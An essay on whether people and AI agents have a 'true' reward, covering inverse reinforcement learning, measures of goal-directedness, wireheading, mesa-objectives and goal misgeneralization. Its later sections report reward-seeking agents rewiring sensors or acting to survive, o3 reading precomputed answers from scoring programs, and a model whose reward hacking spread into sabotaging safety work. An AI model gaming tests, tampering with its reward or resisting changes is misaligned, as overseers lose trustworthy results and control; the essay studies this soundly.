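Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning that a person performs on herself. If he is right, she faces the same problem as any other observer, because she has to assume something about her own planner. After twenty years of smoking, Ruth will conclude that she loves it if she assumes that she acts sensibly, but only that nicotine is strongly addictive if she thinks of herself as an addict.

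Her conclusion can also become true because she has drawn it. Once Ruth believes that she values her breaks, she may start to plan her day around them, even without a cigarette. If a psychologist then asks what she wants, her answer will be accurate, but the same answer would have been false a month earlier. Cushman's theory is a proposal about what rationalisation is for, and some rationalisations surely just protect people's self-esteem. To the extent that he is right, asking someone about her wants can change them.

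### The rational agent inside

Economists who accept that people make mistakes often still hope to recover people's true preferences by correcting for those mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences before they become actions. In their view, economists have assumed that this inner agent exists but have no psychological evidence for it.

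They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. His choices need not involve any error. He may know exactly what cake and fruit taste like and what they do to his health, and simply feel more drawn to whatever is in front of him. He could still feel this way with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and no rule of logic requires him to feel the same in every cafeteria. The method of removing his errors to find out which he really prefers therefore gives a consistent answer only if we assume that his preferences were consistent from the start.

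This objection applies to any version of inverse reinforcement learning that explains Ruth's behaviour as one consistent reward plus errors. In such a version, the planner is the shell and the reward function belongs to the inner agent. The objection also bears on the assumption that people have stable aims and familiar biases. That assumption seems sensible, but anyone who makes it has already assumed the inner agent they claim to discover.

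A defender can reply that we don't need an inner agent to correct a mistake. If a man drinks a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, we know he didn't want petrol, without supposing that he has a complete and consistent ranking of drinks. He was mistaken by his own standard, since he would put the glass down as soon as he learned what was in it. Ruth likewise stopped smoking in the version of her story where a doctor showed her a scan. If she had been underestimating the danger, her earlier smoking was partly due to a factual mistake, and we can discount it as evidence of what she wanted.

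The reply works for mistakes like these, which people take back once they know the facts. But correcting Ruth's mistakes one at a time won't necessarily lead to a single reward function. The man in the cafeteria has made no such mistake, and Ruth may know all the facts about cigarettes and still want one on Monday but not on Sunday.

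## If every model of an agent is approximate, is there a true reward to find?

If correcting Ruth's mistakes doesn't lead to a single reward function, perhaps she has no true reward. A reward function is part of a model, and people often say that models of agents are always approximations. They may mean any of four things:

- The model idealises. It includes something false that makes it simpler, such as a γ that is the same for Ruth every day.
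- The model omits detail. A model of her smoking need not mention the colour of the packet.
- The model depends on where the modeller draws the line between the agent and its environment.
- The modeller is part of the world, and can't hold a complete model of it or of herself.

Existing models of people idealise them and leave things out, and even the best models that Eckstein and colleagues tested often mispredicted people's choices. But some agents' reward functions can be described exactly. Three numbers fully specify the one in Jensen's cliff problem, and AlphaZero's programmers wrote its reward themselves. Still, as Turner argued, an agent need not pursue the signal that trains it, so its aims may be unclear even when we know its reward signal exactly. It is an open question how far better models of people could avoid idealisation.

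### Where the agent ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a standard definition of an agent with four conditions, and claim that each condition depends on a choice:

- **Boundary.** An agent is separate from its surroundings. But in an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand may count as part of her or not, depending on what she is doing.
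- **Source of action.** An agent produces its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Which parts of a system count as sources depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- **Goal.** An agent has a goal. But some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. We need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless.
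- **Adaptation.** An agent adjusts its behaviour to what it observes. A fixed rule such as "heat when cold" is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Since an agent must meet all four conditions, they conclude that agency depends on the frame too.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. Their conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but their premises are weaker. They claim only that plausible sets of variables disagree in some cases about the source of an action, and their claim about adaptation covers many systems rather than all. Some systems might count as agents in every plausible frame, and the choice of frame would not change the result for them.

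They also call the choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because there are others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking forward through a train may move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and we can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed.

Something similar may be possible for reward. Suppose Ruth leaves her cigarettes in the car overnight. If the agent is only the part of her that plans, the craving is a hazard in its environment, and its reward function can be about health alone. If the agent is the whole person, the reward function has to include the nicotine. The two functions differ because the craving is outside the agent in the first model and inside it in the second, and neither model is wrong about Ruth. Whether this dependence on the agent's boundary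 makes agency arbitrary is contested, and nobody has yet supplied a general rule for converting one frame's reward function into another's.

### A model inside the world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei, who fits the textbook model of an agent, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and has a mind large enough to hold all of it. Emmy, who is more like a real person, is part of the world she is trying to change. No clear line separates her from her surroundings, she is smaller than the world, she can think about and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

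Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world. If her memory has n bits, it has 2ⁿ possible states. A world that contains her memory and one coin has twice as many, so her memory can't have a separate state for each state of the world. For the same reason, she can't keep a full record of her own memory and have room left to think about it. She can still know her own design, since a computer program can contain its own source code.

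This limit is therefore well established, but it doesn't stop Emmy from knowing her reward function, which might be a small part of her design. She could store the three numbers in the cliff problem without storing a description of every stone in the cliff.

Defining what it means for her to maximise reward is harder. Suppose she wants only money and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $5, she gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so calculating its expected reward in the usual way would require dividing by zero.

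Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It may prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and so take the $5. The claim about the $10 is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. Löb's theorem guarantees that, with enough time to search, this agent will find the proof and take the $5. Its reward function is definite, but we lack a good account of how an agent that can predict itself should compare its options. Ruth is never that certain of what she will do, so this is a problem for the theory of maximising more than for a description of her.

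An agent's own model of the world may also be wrong about what exists. Imagine a man who lives to please the spirits of his ancestors and then comes to believe that there are no spirits. His reward function assigned numbers to states of the spirits, and it doesn't determine what number to assign to a world without them. *Embedded Agency* lists this problem, an "ontological crisis", as unsolved. Here the approximation does leave his reward undetermined, because he used the faulty model to form his aims. A psychologist's crude model of him would not have that effect.

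### Stripes in the noise

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we can describe someone's aims correctly without finding them as separate objects in her brain. We use physics to predict where a stone will fall, and we use an alarm clock's design to predict when it will ring. To predict a chess player's moves, we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat her as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to act accordingly.

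In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett defends a mild realism about the beliefs and desires we attribute in this way. His example is a set of pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating stripes of ten black and ten white, with different amounts of random noise. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If noise has changed 1% of the dots, we can instead describe the stripes and list the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the exceptions take about 90 bits. If noise has changed half the dots, listing the 450 exceptions takes 4,500 bits, which is longer than the full list. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the full list, even if that description contains errors.

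"Ruth wants to see her sister" is useful in the same way. It summarises her phone calls, train journeys and birthday presents, and it remains useful even if she sometimes forgets to call.

Philosophers disagree about how realist this view is. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes the intentional stance to mean roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how committed Dennett is to realism and proposes a stricter criterion. On this criterion, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate the system's states into the pattern. This would rule out interpreting a rock as a chess player, because the program itself would have to contain everything needed to play chess, so it would not be short.

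### A robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a case in which talking about goals is misleading. A robot moves forward and scans its surroundings with a camera. When the blue in part of the image passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at that spot and moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that it was trying to destroy blue objects.

But if a projector produces a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram and leaves the projector alone. If someone puts colour-reversing glasses over its camera, it shoots at things that aren't blue and doesn't try to remove the glasses. Alexander concludes that the robot is just carrying out its program, not minimising or maximising anything.

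We could still accurately describe the robot as having a goal if we said the goal was to fire whenever its camera registers blue. But this would only repeat the robot's program, which is short enough to use directly.

The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to people, because nobody has a short program that predicts what Ruth will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a better comparison, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead. It also just converts inputs into outputs. But a full description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and explains a great deal. So we can't conclude that a system has no goal just because it only carries out its program.

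### Three tests for a thermostat

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make this comparison between two kinds of explanation for a series of actions. A "device" responds in set ways to what is in front of it, while an "agent" usually takes the best step towards some goal. They give each kind a prior probability of one half, then calculate which kind the actions support.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another path, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was far more likely if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but allowing occasional changes of goal reversed that result. Someone who insists that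 Ruth has a single constant goal could likewise mistake her for a machine.

A thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "switch on the heating when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. If they also predict the same behaviour, watching the thermostat for longer won't favour either.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

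In their example, a mouse can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, heading right succeeds with probability 0.3. A mouse that learns of the change and starts heading left passes the test.

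A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts but the finished policy doesn't. Ruth's smoking after coffee could be like the finished policy if she would still light up after learning that the cigarettes contained no nicotine. Her decision to quit after seeing a scan is the kind of change the test requires.

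Their test can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The answer depends on which variables the model includes, since the position would look like the goal in a model that left out the cheese. But the answer isn't arbitrary, because adding the cheese would expose the mistake.

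The third test, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), gives a score instead of a verdict. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of reliability than by assuming that it chooses at random. The score is the average difference in the log probability of the system's actual decisions under the two assumptions, using the degree of reliability that fits best.

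They work out the score for a mouse that approaches cheese 80% of the time, and the same numbers apply to a simple thermostat. Suppose the room is equally often too cold and too warm, the thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and it makes the right choice 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the right choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation for other thermostats and another possible goal gives:

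| Thermostat | Goal: a comfortable room | Goal: having the heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Wired backwards, so always wrong | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.69 means each decision doubles the odds in favour of the goal over chance. The thermostat with reversed wiring gets the full score because the measure detects systematic failure as well as success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative sign. The last row shows how much the score depends on the choice of goal, as Abel and colleagues would expect. But once someone specifies the goal and the situations, the score is a fact about the thermostat.

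In a simulation, MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier by enlarging the area that counted as reaching it. The best policy's score for that goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. For example, Ruth spends most days within ten miles of her flat, but this is little evidence that she aims to.

The score is less useful for finding a person's ultimate aim. Suppose Ruth's choices can affect her health next year only through the state of her lungs next month. MacDermott and colleagues prove that she must then score at least as high for her lungs next month as for her health next year, if we allow any utility function over each. The score therefore can't show that healthy lungs are only a means. They also warn that the score can change with circumstances, and that a low score may only mean that the modeller didn't measure what the system was pursuing.

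The thermostat is thus a borderline agent on the first test, not an agent on the second if its designers are left out, and as goal-directed as possible on the third if it is always right. Its behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the tests use different features of that behaviour to decide whether to call it an "agent".

### Temperature and centres of gravity

We can use these distinctions to test the argument from approximation, which is that there is no fact about true reward because true reward is a parameter of a model and every such model is approximate.

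The second premise is false for AlphaZero's reward signal, but someone could restrict the argument to people. The conclusion still wouldn't follow, because the same reasoning would rule out facts about temperature. Temperature is a parameter in models that treat the water in a bath as if it had settled into a uniform state, which it never quite does. Yet it is a fact that a bath at 60 °C will scald someone and a bath at 38 °C won't.

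Centres of gravity are another counterexample. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett calls a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction, because it has a location but no mass or colour. A hoop's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle. Even so, we can use a tilted chair's centre of gravity to predict whether it will fall over or drop back when we let go. Dennett thinks the self is an abstraction of this kind too.

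The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Dennett quotes in *Real Patterns*, calls himself a realist about centres of gravity. He points out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, and that these pulls add up to a force through a single point. Dretske and Dennett would make the same predictions about the Moon and the chair, so little in physics depends on which of them is right.

An abstraction can be precisely defined and still be uninformative. Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It has an exact location but is useless. The reward function that gives Ruth a reward of 1 for whatever she does is just as useless.

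Temperature is informative partly because different ways of measuring it agree. A mercury thermometer and an electrical one give nearly the same reading, and a more careful model of the water changes the figure only slightly. We can ask whether different ways of identifying a reward also agree, and whether the results change less and less as the models improve.

In rats that lack sodium, behaviour, tongue movements and recordings of dopamine cells all point to a desire for salt. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for drive is an idealisation, but that is no reason to doubt that these rats want salt.

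The methods give different answers about whether Ruth wants to smoke. Her behaviour on Monday suggests that she wants cigarettes, she says that she wants to quit, and a better model of craving explains the conflict without removing it. A bath has no single temperature just after someone has turned on the hot tap. The water may be 55 °C near the tap and 30 °C at the other end. Similarly, it can be true that on Sunday night Ruth wanted never to smoke again, and that on Monday morning she wanted a cigarette, even if no single reward function is truly hers.

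Even where the methods agree, some features of a reward function, such as its unit of measurement, are only conventions. If there is a fact about someone's true reward, it concerns what all the equivalent functions have in common.

The most serious threat to the idea of a true reward is that two models may fit a person's behaviour equally well but disagree about what the person wants. Dennett accepts that no deeper fact would then settle which model was right, though he thinks such ties are extremely unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they are easy to construct if the models can treat the person as irrational in any way. The intentional stance excludes their strangest examples by treating people as roughly rational. But Ruth can be described as someone who wants to quit smoking and usually fails, or as someone who wants to smoke and regrets it on Sundays. Both descriptions make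 her irrational some of the time, so the intentional stance doesn't obviously exclude either.

### Best for what?

We could choose the best model of Ruth, but different models can be best for different purposes. Suppose she has coffee every morning and smokes on six mornings out of seven. One model gives her an 86% chance of smoking on any morning. Another gives her an 86% chance after coffee and a 30% chance without it.

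While Ruth keeps drinking coffee, the two models make identical predictions, so a tobacco company that only wants to forecast sales has no reason to prefer the second. The company might do best with an unrestricted neural network like the one Eckstein and colleagues tested, which doesn't specify what Ruth wants.

A psychologist who wants to explain Ruth's smoking needs to know how it would change if her circumstances did. If her coffee machine broke and she smoked much less, that would support the second model. Kenton and colleagues' test is useful here because it depends on how behaviour would change if actions had different consequences.

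A doctor advising her could use the second model to suggest tea. But he also has to decide whether the craving is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it, and the percentages fit both descriptions. He could ask which of her wants she would stand by once she knew the facts. That is a sensible standard, but he has to choose it, and she might still give different answers on Sunday and Monday.

For the man who mistook petrol for gin, it is best to assume he wants gin whether our purpose is to predict, explain or advise. Ruth's case is harder because the doctor and the tobacco company could agree on every prediction about her and still disagree about her true reward. Even with a more accurate model, the doctor would still have to decide whether to serve what she wanted on Sunday or what she wants on Monday.

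## Does maximising the agent's reward differ from maximising its designer's utility?

Suppose the doctor sides with the Ruth of Sunday night. Every morning he has her blow into a breath tester, and he pays her £10 if it detects no smoking. He will judge the scheme by how many cigarettes she avoids, although he pays her for clean tests. Base utility is the utility function by which a designer judges an agent's results. Here the doctor is the designer, the base utility rises with every cigarette Ruth doesn't smoke, and the payments serve as the reward.

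Earning as much as possible will also keep Ruth off cigarettes, provided the tester is accurate whatever she does, she can work out how to earn the most, and she is trying to earn it. If a friend can blow into the tester for her, she can smoke and still collect £10. If she forgets about tomorrow's payment whenever a craving comes, paying her a few pence for each hour without smoking might work better, even though the doctor doesn't care about individual hours. And after a month she may stay off cigarettes because she likes being able to run upstairs, without thinking about the money.

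The agent's reward and its designer's utility needn't be the same function, because doubling every reward or adding a shaping term leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They do match in AlphaZero, because its programmers wanted it to win, rewarded it for winning and gave it no way to alter the score.

### A box that alters the evidence

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered what ideal agents would do if they could tamper with their own observations. Everything such an agent observes, including its reward, passes through a "delusion box" that the agent can program. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. They compared four agents:

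| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Yes, to display the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Quickly observing that it has reached a goal | Yes, to display the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to display something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because its own program can teach it little |

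The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it full reward. The first amount is larger once

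P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of having one. If honest work earns 0.9, it will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Raising the reward for honest work can therefore delay the tampering a little but can't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program as well. The reward-seeking agent could now lose reward, because an altered program might stop using the box. In a simplified version, the agent gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its program stays intact. It therefore does best by behaving like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

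Ring and Orseau compare using the box to using drugs, except that the reward-seeking agent alters only its reward and still sees the rest of the world clearly. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must also replace their other observations, which Ring and Orseau think is more like what people do to themselves.

Most of these results are informal arguments, not proofs, and they concern agents that no computer could run. More importantly, the reward-seeking agent by definition takes whichever action it expects to bring the most future reward. So the thought experiment shows what follows if an agent pursues its reward signal, but not whether an agent that learned from reward would pursue it.

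### True utility and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with two separate quantities. The state s includes everything relevant, such as the position on a chessboard and the condition of the agent's sensors. The true utility u*(s) is what the state is worth by the designer's standard, so it is the base utility. A judge looks at the state and issues an inner reward equal to u*(s). The agent observes only

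r = d(u*(s))

where d is whatever the sensors do to the judge's reward on the way. If the sensors are working, d leaves the number unchanged. If the agent has rewired them, d might turn every number into 1.

Say a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and has a 60% chance of winning if it plays normally. It could instead rewire its sensor and lose the game by neglecting it.

| Choice | Expected observed reward | Expected true utility |
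|---|---|---|
| Play normally | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rewire the sensor | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises its reward, r, will rewire the sensor, while one that maximises its designer's utility, u*, will play chess. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Nozick's experience machine, which the reward maximiser would enter and the utility maximiser would refuse.

Giving an agent the true utility function, u*, requires someone to write it down, which is easy for chess but very hard for an aim like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent start out unsure about u* and learn about it from reward. This doesn't help by itself. They prove that an agent which takes every observed reward at face value will value its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does, because it can manufacture evidence that whatever it has done has high utility.

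Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions that keep two of the agent's predictions consistent. Suppose the agent is unsure of the rules and gives a position a 50% chance of being a win. It should expect a reward of 1 half the time. If it also predicts that it will certainly observe a 1 in that position after rewiring its sensor, the two predictions disagree and the rewiring is forbidden. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk is evidence that there is some, but deciding to look shouldn't be, and it would be if you had also decided to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

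They prove that an agent restricted in this way chooses actions by how good it expects the resulting state of the world to be, given its current beliefs about the true utility function u*, and not by the reward it expects to see. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering. But the proof only covers an agent that makes a single choice, and the argument that the agent will learn u* assumes that its reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. They also leave open how to give an agent suitable initial beliefs.

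Everitt and Hutter's result shows how much de Font-Reaulx's view of reward signals as evidence depends on people discounting the signals they have manufactured. A person who treated her pleasures as evidence of value without asking where they came from would be as easy to lead astray as someone who wanted only the pleasures.

### Caring about what is out of sight

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) starts with how he cares about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is glad that they are reasonably happy. He judges this by his mental model of the house, built from past observations, not by what he currently sees or hears. Deceiving himself about the dogs would do nothing for them, so he has no reason to do it. He can still watch a film, because he knows that what he sees on the screen isn't evidence about the real world.

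He proposes building artificial agents the same way. The agent first infers a model of its environment from what it has done and observed, then calculates utility from the state of the model. It then has no reason to program the delusion box, because it knows that doing so doesn't improve the world outside the box. Similarly, if Ruth wants healthy lungs, she gains nothing by having her friend take the breath test.

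Defining the utility is difficult because someone has to do it before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and having it look for whatever in its model fits them. He acknowledges that nothing may fit. The man who lived to please his ancestors' spirits had the same problem when he stopped believing in spirits. Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof.

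The agent's model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by tampering with its reward, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. But people like Ruth tamper with their reward even when they know what they are doing, so Hibbard's remedy may work only partly for them.

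### Fish and bait

So far, the designer has done best when the agent cares about exactly what the designer does. This changes if the agent has limited abilities. Suppose a designer wants fish. Fishing without bait catches 1 fish per step, and fishing with bait catches 10 but uses up the bait. Fetching bait takes a step, during which the agent catches nothing. The agent considers only the reward for its next action.

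| Situation | Action | Fish caught | Reward for fish alone | Reward with a bonus for bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bait | Fish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No bait | Fetch bait | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Has bait | Fish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Has bait | Fetch more bait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's reward is the number of fish it catches, it never fetches bait, because fetching bait earns 0 and fishing without bait earns 1. It catches 1 fish per step. If it also gets a bonus of 2 for fetching bait when it has none, it alternates between fetching bait and catching 10 fish, which averages 5 fish per step. The designer gets five times as many fish, even though the agent's reward is no longer just the number of fish.

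An agent that looked two steps ahead wouldn't need the bonus. It would see that fetching bait and then fishing brings 10 fish, while fishing twice without bait brings 2. The bonus makes up for the designed agent's poor foresight, but it can do harm if circumstances change. If the fish became scarce and bait raised the catch only to 1.5, the agent would do better to fish without bait. But the bonus would still lead it to fetch bait every other step, so it would average 0.75 fish per step instead of 1.

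*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the optimal reward problem, in which a designer with her own standard for judging behaviour has to choose which reward function to build into the agent.

### Worms, water and boxes

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Sorg and colleagues compared a reward only for eating worms with rewards that added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place.

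In one experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From some places it needed to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. The bonus helped a lot at intermediate depths, where a bird with the best reward sometimes did as well as one that planned two steps further with the worm reward. The bonus made no difference at a depth of eight or more, or at a depth of zero, where the bird behaved randomly whatever its reward.

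In another experiment the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report how many worms birds of this kind ate on average in a lifetime of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Worms only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Worms, plus a large bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

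The bird rewarded only for finding worms did far worse than the one rewarded for nothing. The first bird's model of the world assumed that only what it could currently observe mattered, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. With the bonus, it searched each corridor in turn, even though its model was no better. But in Sorg and colleagues' runs, even the best reward brought only 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that kept track of where it had already looked.

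Agents with other limitations needed other rewards. In a world with a dark room, the bird couldn't tell two places inside the room apart. When it was rewarded only for worms, it kept entering the room expecting to come out on the other side, but came out on the side it had entered. When it was also penalised for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong, it took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. Almost the same reward worked well in a second world, where a giant fan blew the bird backwards.

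Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already asked which rewards would suit an agent that learns by trial and error. Their agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scored one point for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no points, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

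The best reward function made being hungry and thirsty worse (−0.05) than being only hungry (−0.01). Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone included some penalty for thirst. The agent ate less if this penalty was too small or too large. Some agents got so much reward for not being thirsty that they hardly left the water.

In their other experiment, food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half open. The agent therefore spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which would have looked like play to an observer who saw only that half of its life. When the food appeared, the agent had already learned to open the boxes.

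Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying out thousands of candidates in tiny worlds. Their results show that a better reward can exist, but not that a designer could easily find it. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with unlimited abilities would do just as well with the designer's own reward. People's abilities are limited, so even a designer who perfectly understood what was good for Ruth might have had reason to make her enjoy something else.

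### What reward leaves behind

All these agents were built to pursue the reward they were given. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward does not generally produce such agents. In one example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to. If it now cares about rubbish, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing and leave the floor dirty.

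Certain reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to end up with the policy that collects the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs assume the learner tries every action. If people learned this way, anyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug that was rewarding enough. Real learners avoid many actions altogether, and someone who has never tried heroin can decide never to find out how rewarding it is.

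Critics of the essay reply that even a simple learning rule can produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose a designer trains two networks to choose between two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, with the rewards sometimes swapped. One network has no memory, while the other receives a record of its past choices and rewards. The designer stops all training while the left lever gives the reward, then swaps the rewards. The network without a memory keeps pulling the left lever forever. The other pulls it a few times, gets nothing and switches to the right. Since it adapts after training has stopped, it must have learned a way of finding reward and not just a habit.

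This is a good counterexample to the claim that simple reward training never yields a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the levers give the agent nothing to care about except reward. The robot's training involved rubbish, bins and a floor as well as a button, and any of these could have become its aim. In 2025 Turner also conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, because they learn from human writing before anyone rewards them.

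### Objectives learned in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes an agent's base objective from its learned objective, or "mesa-objective". The base objective is the standard a training process uses to select among possible agents, such as total reward. If the resulting agent itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, that goal is its learned objective. An agent that acts only from fixed habits has no learned objective.

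The base objective can differ from the base utility. In the doctor's scheme, the base utility concerns cigarettes, the base objective is the money Ruth earns from clean tests, and her learned objective might be to please the doctor. The doctor may therefore pay for the wrong thing, or Ruth may want something else even if he pays for the right one.

A well-known example of the latter comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained programs on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the programs often ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was correct, but on the training levels, getting the coin and going right earned the same amount. The tests of agency that Kenton,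 MacDermott and their colleagues proposed could be used to examine whether such a small program had an objective or only a habit of moving right.

Language models are a harder case, because they can reason explicitly about how someone will score them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that cheated on programming tasks. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes looked for the answer that the scoring program had already calculated instead of computing it. When asked about such behaviour, it said this wasn't what the user wanted, so it wasn't confused about the task. But cheating in METR's tests earned it no training reward. It may have come to want high scores for their own sake, or it may have acquired a habit of exploiting tests.

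An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the circumstances in which a model earns its reward also affect what it learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other situations, for instance by sabotaging AI safety work. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as readily but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases. This supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever produced an action, and it is hard to explain if reward simply makes a model want reward.

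### A planner and her demon

Some of Turner's critics think that people pursue reward, even if badly, because they can predict it and choose the plan they expect to bring the most. Byrnes responds in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* by describing a planner that learns from reward but usually wants other things.

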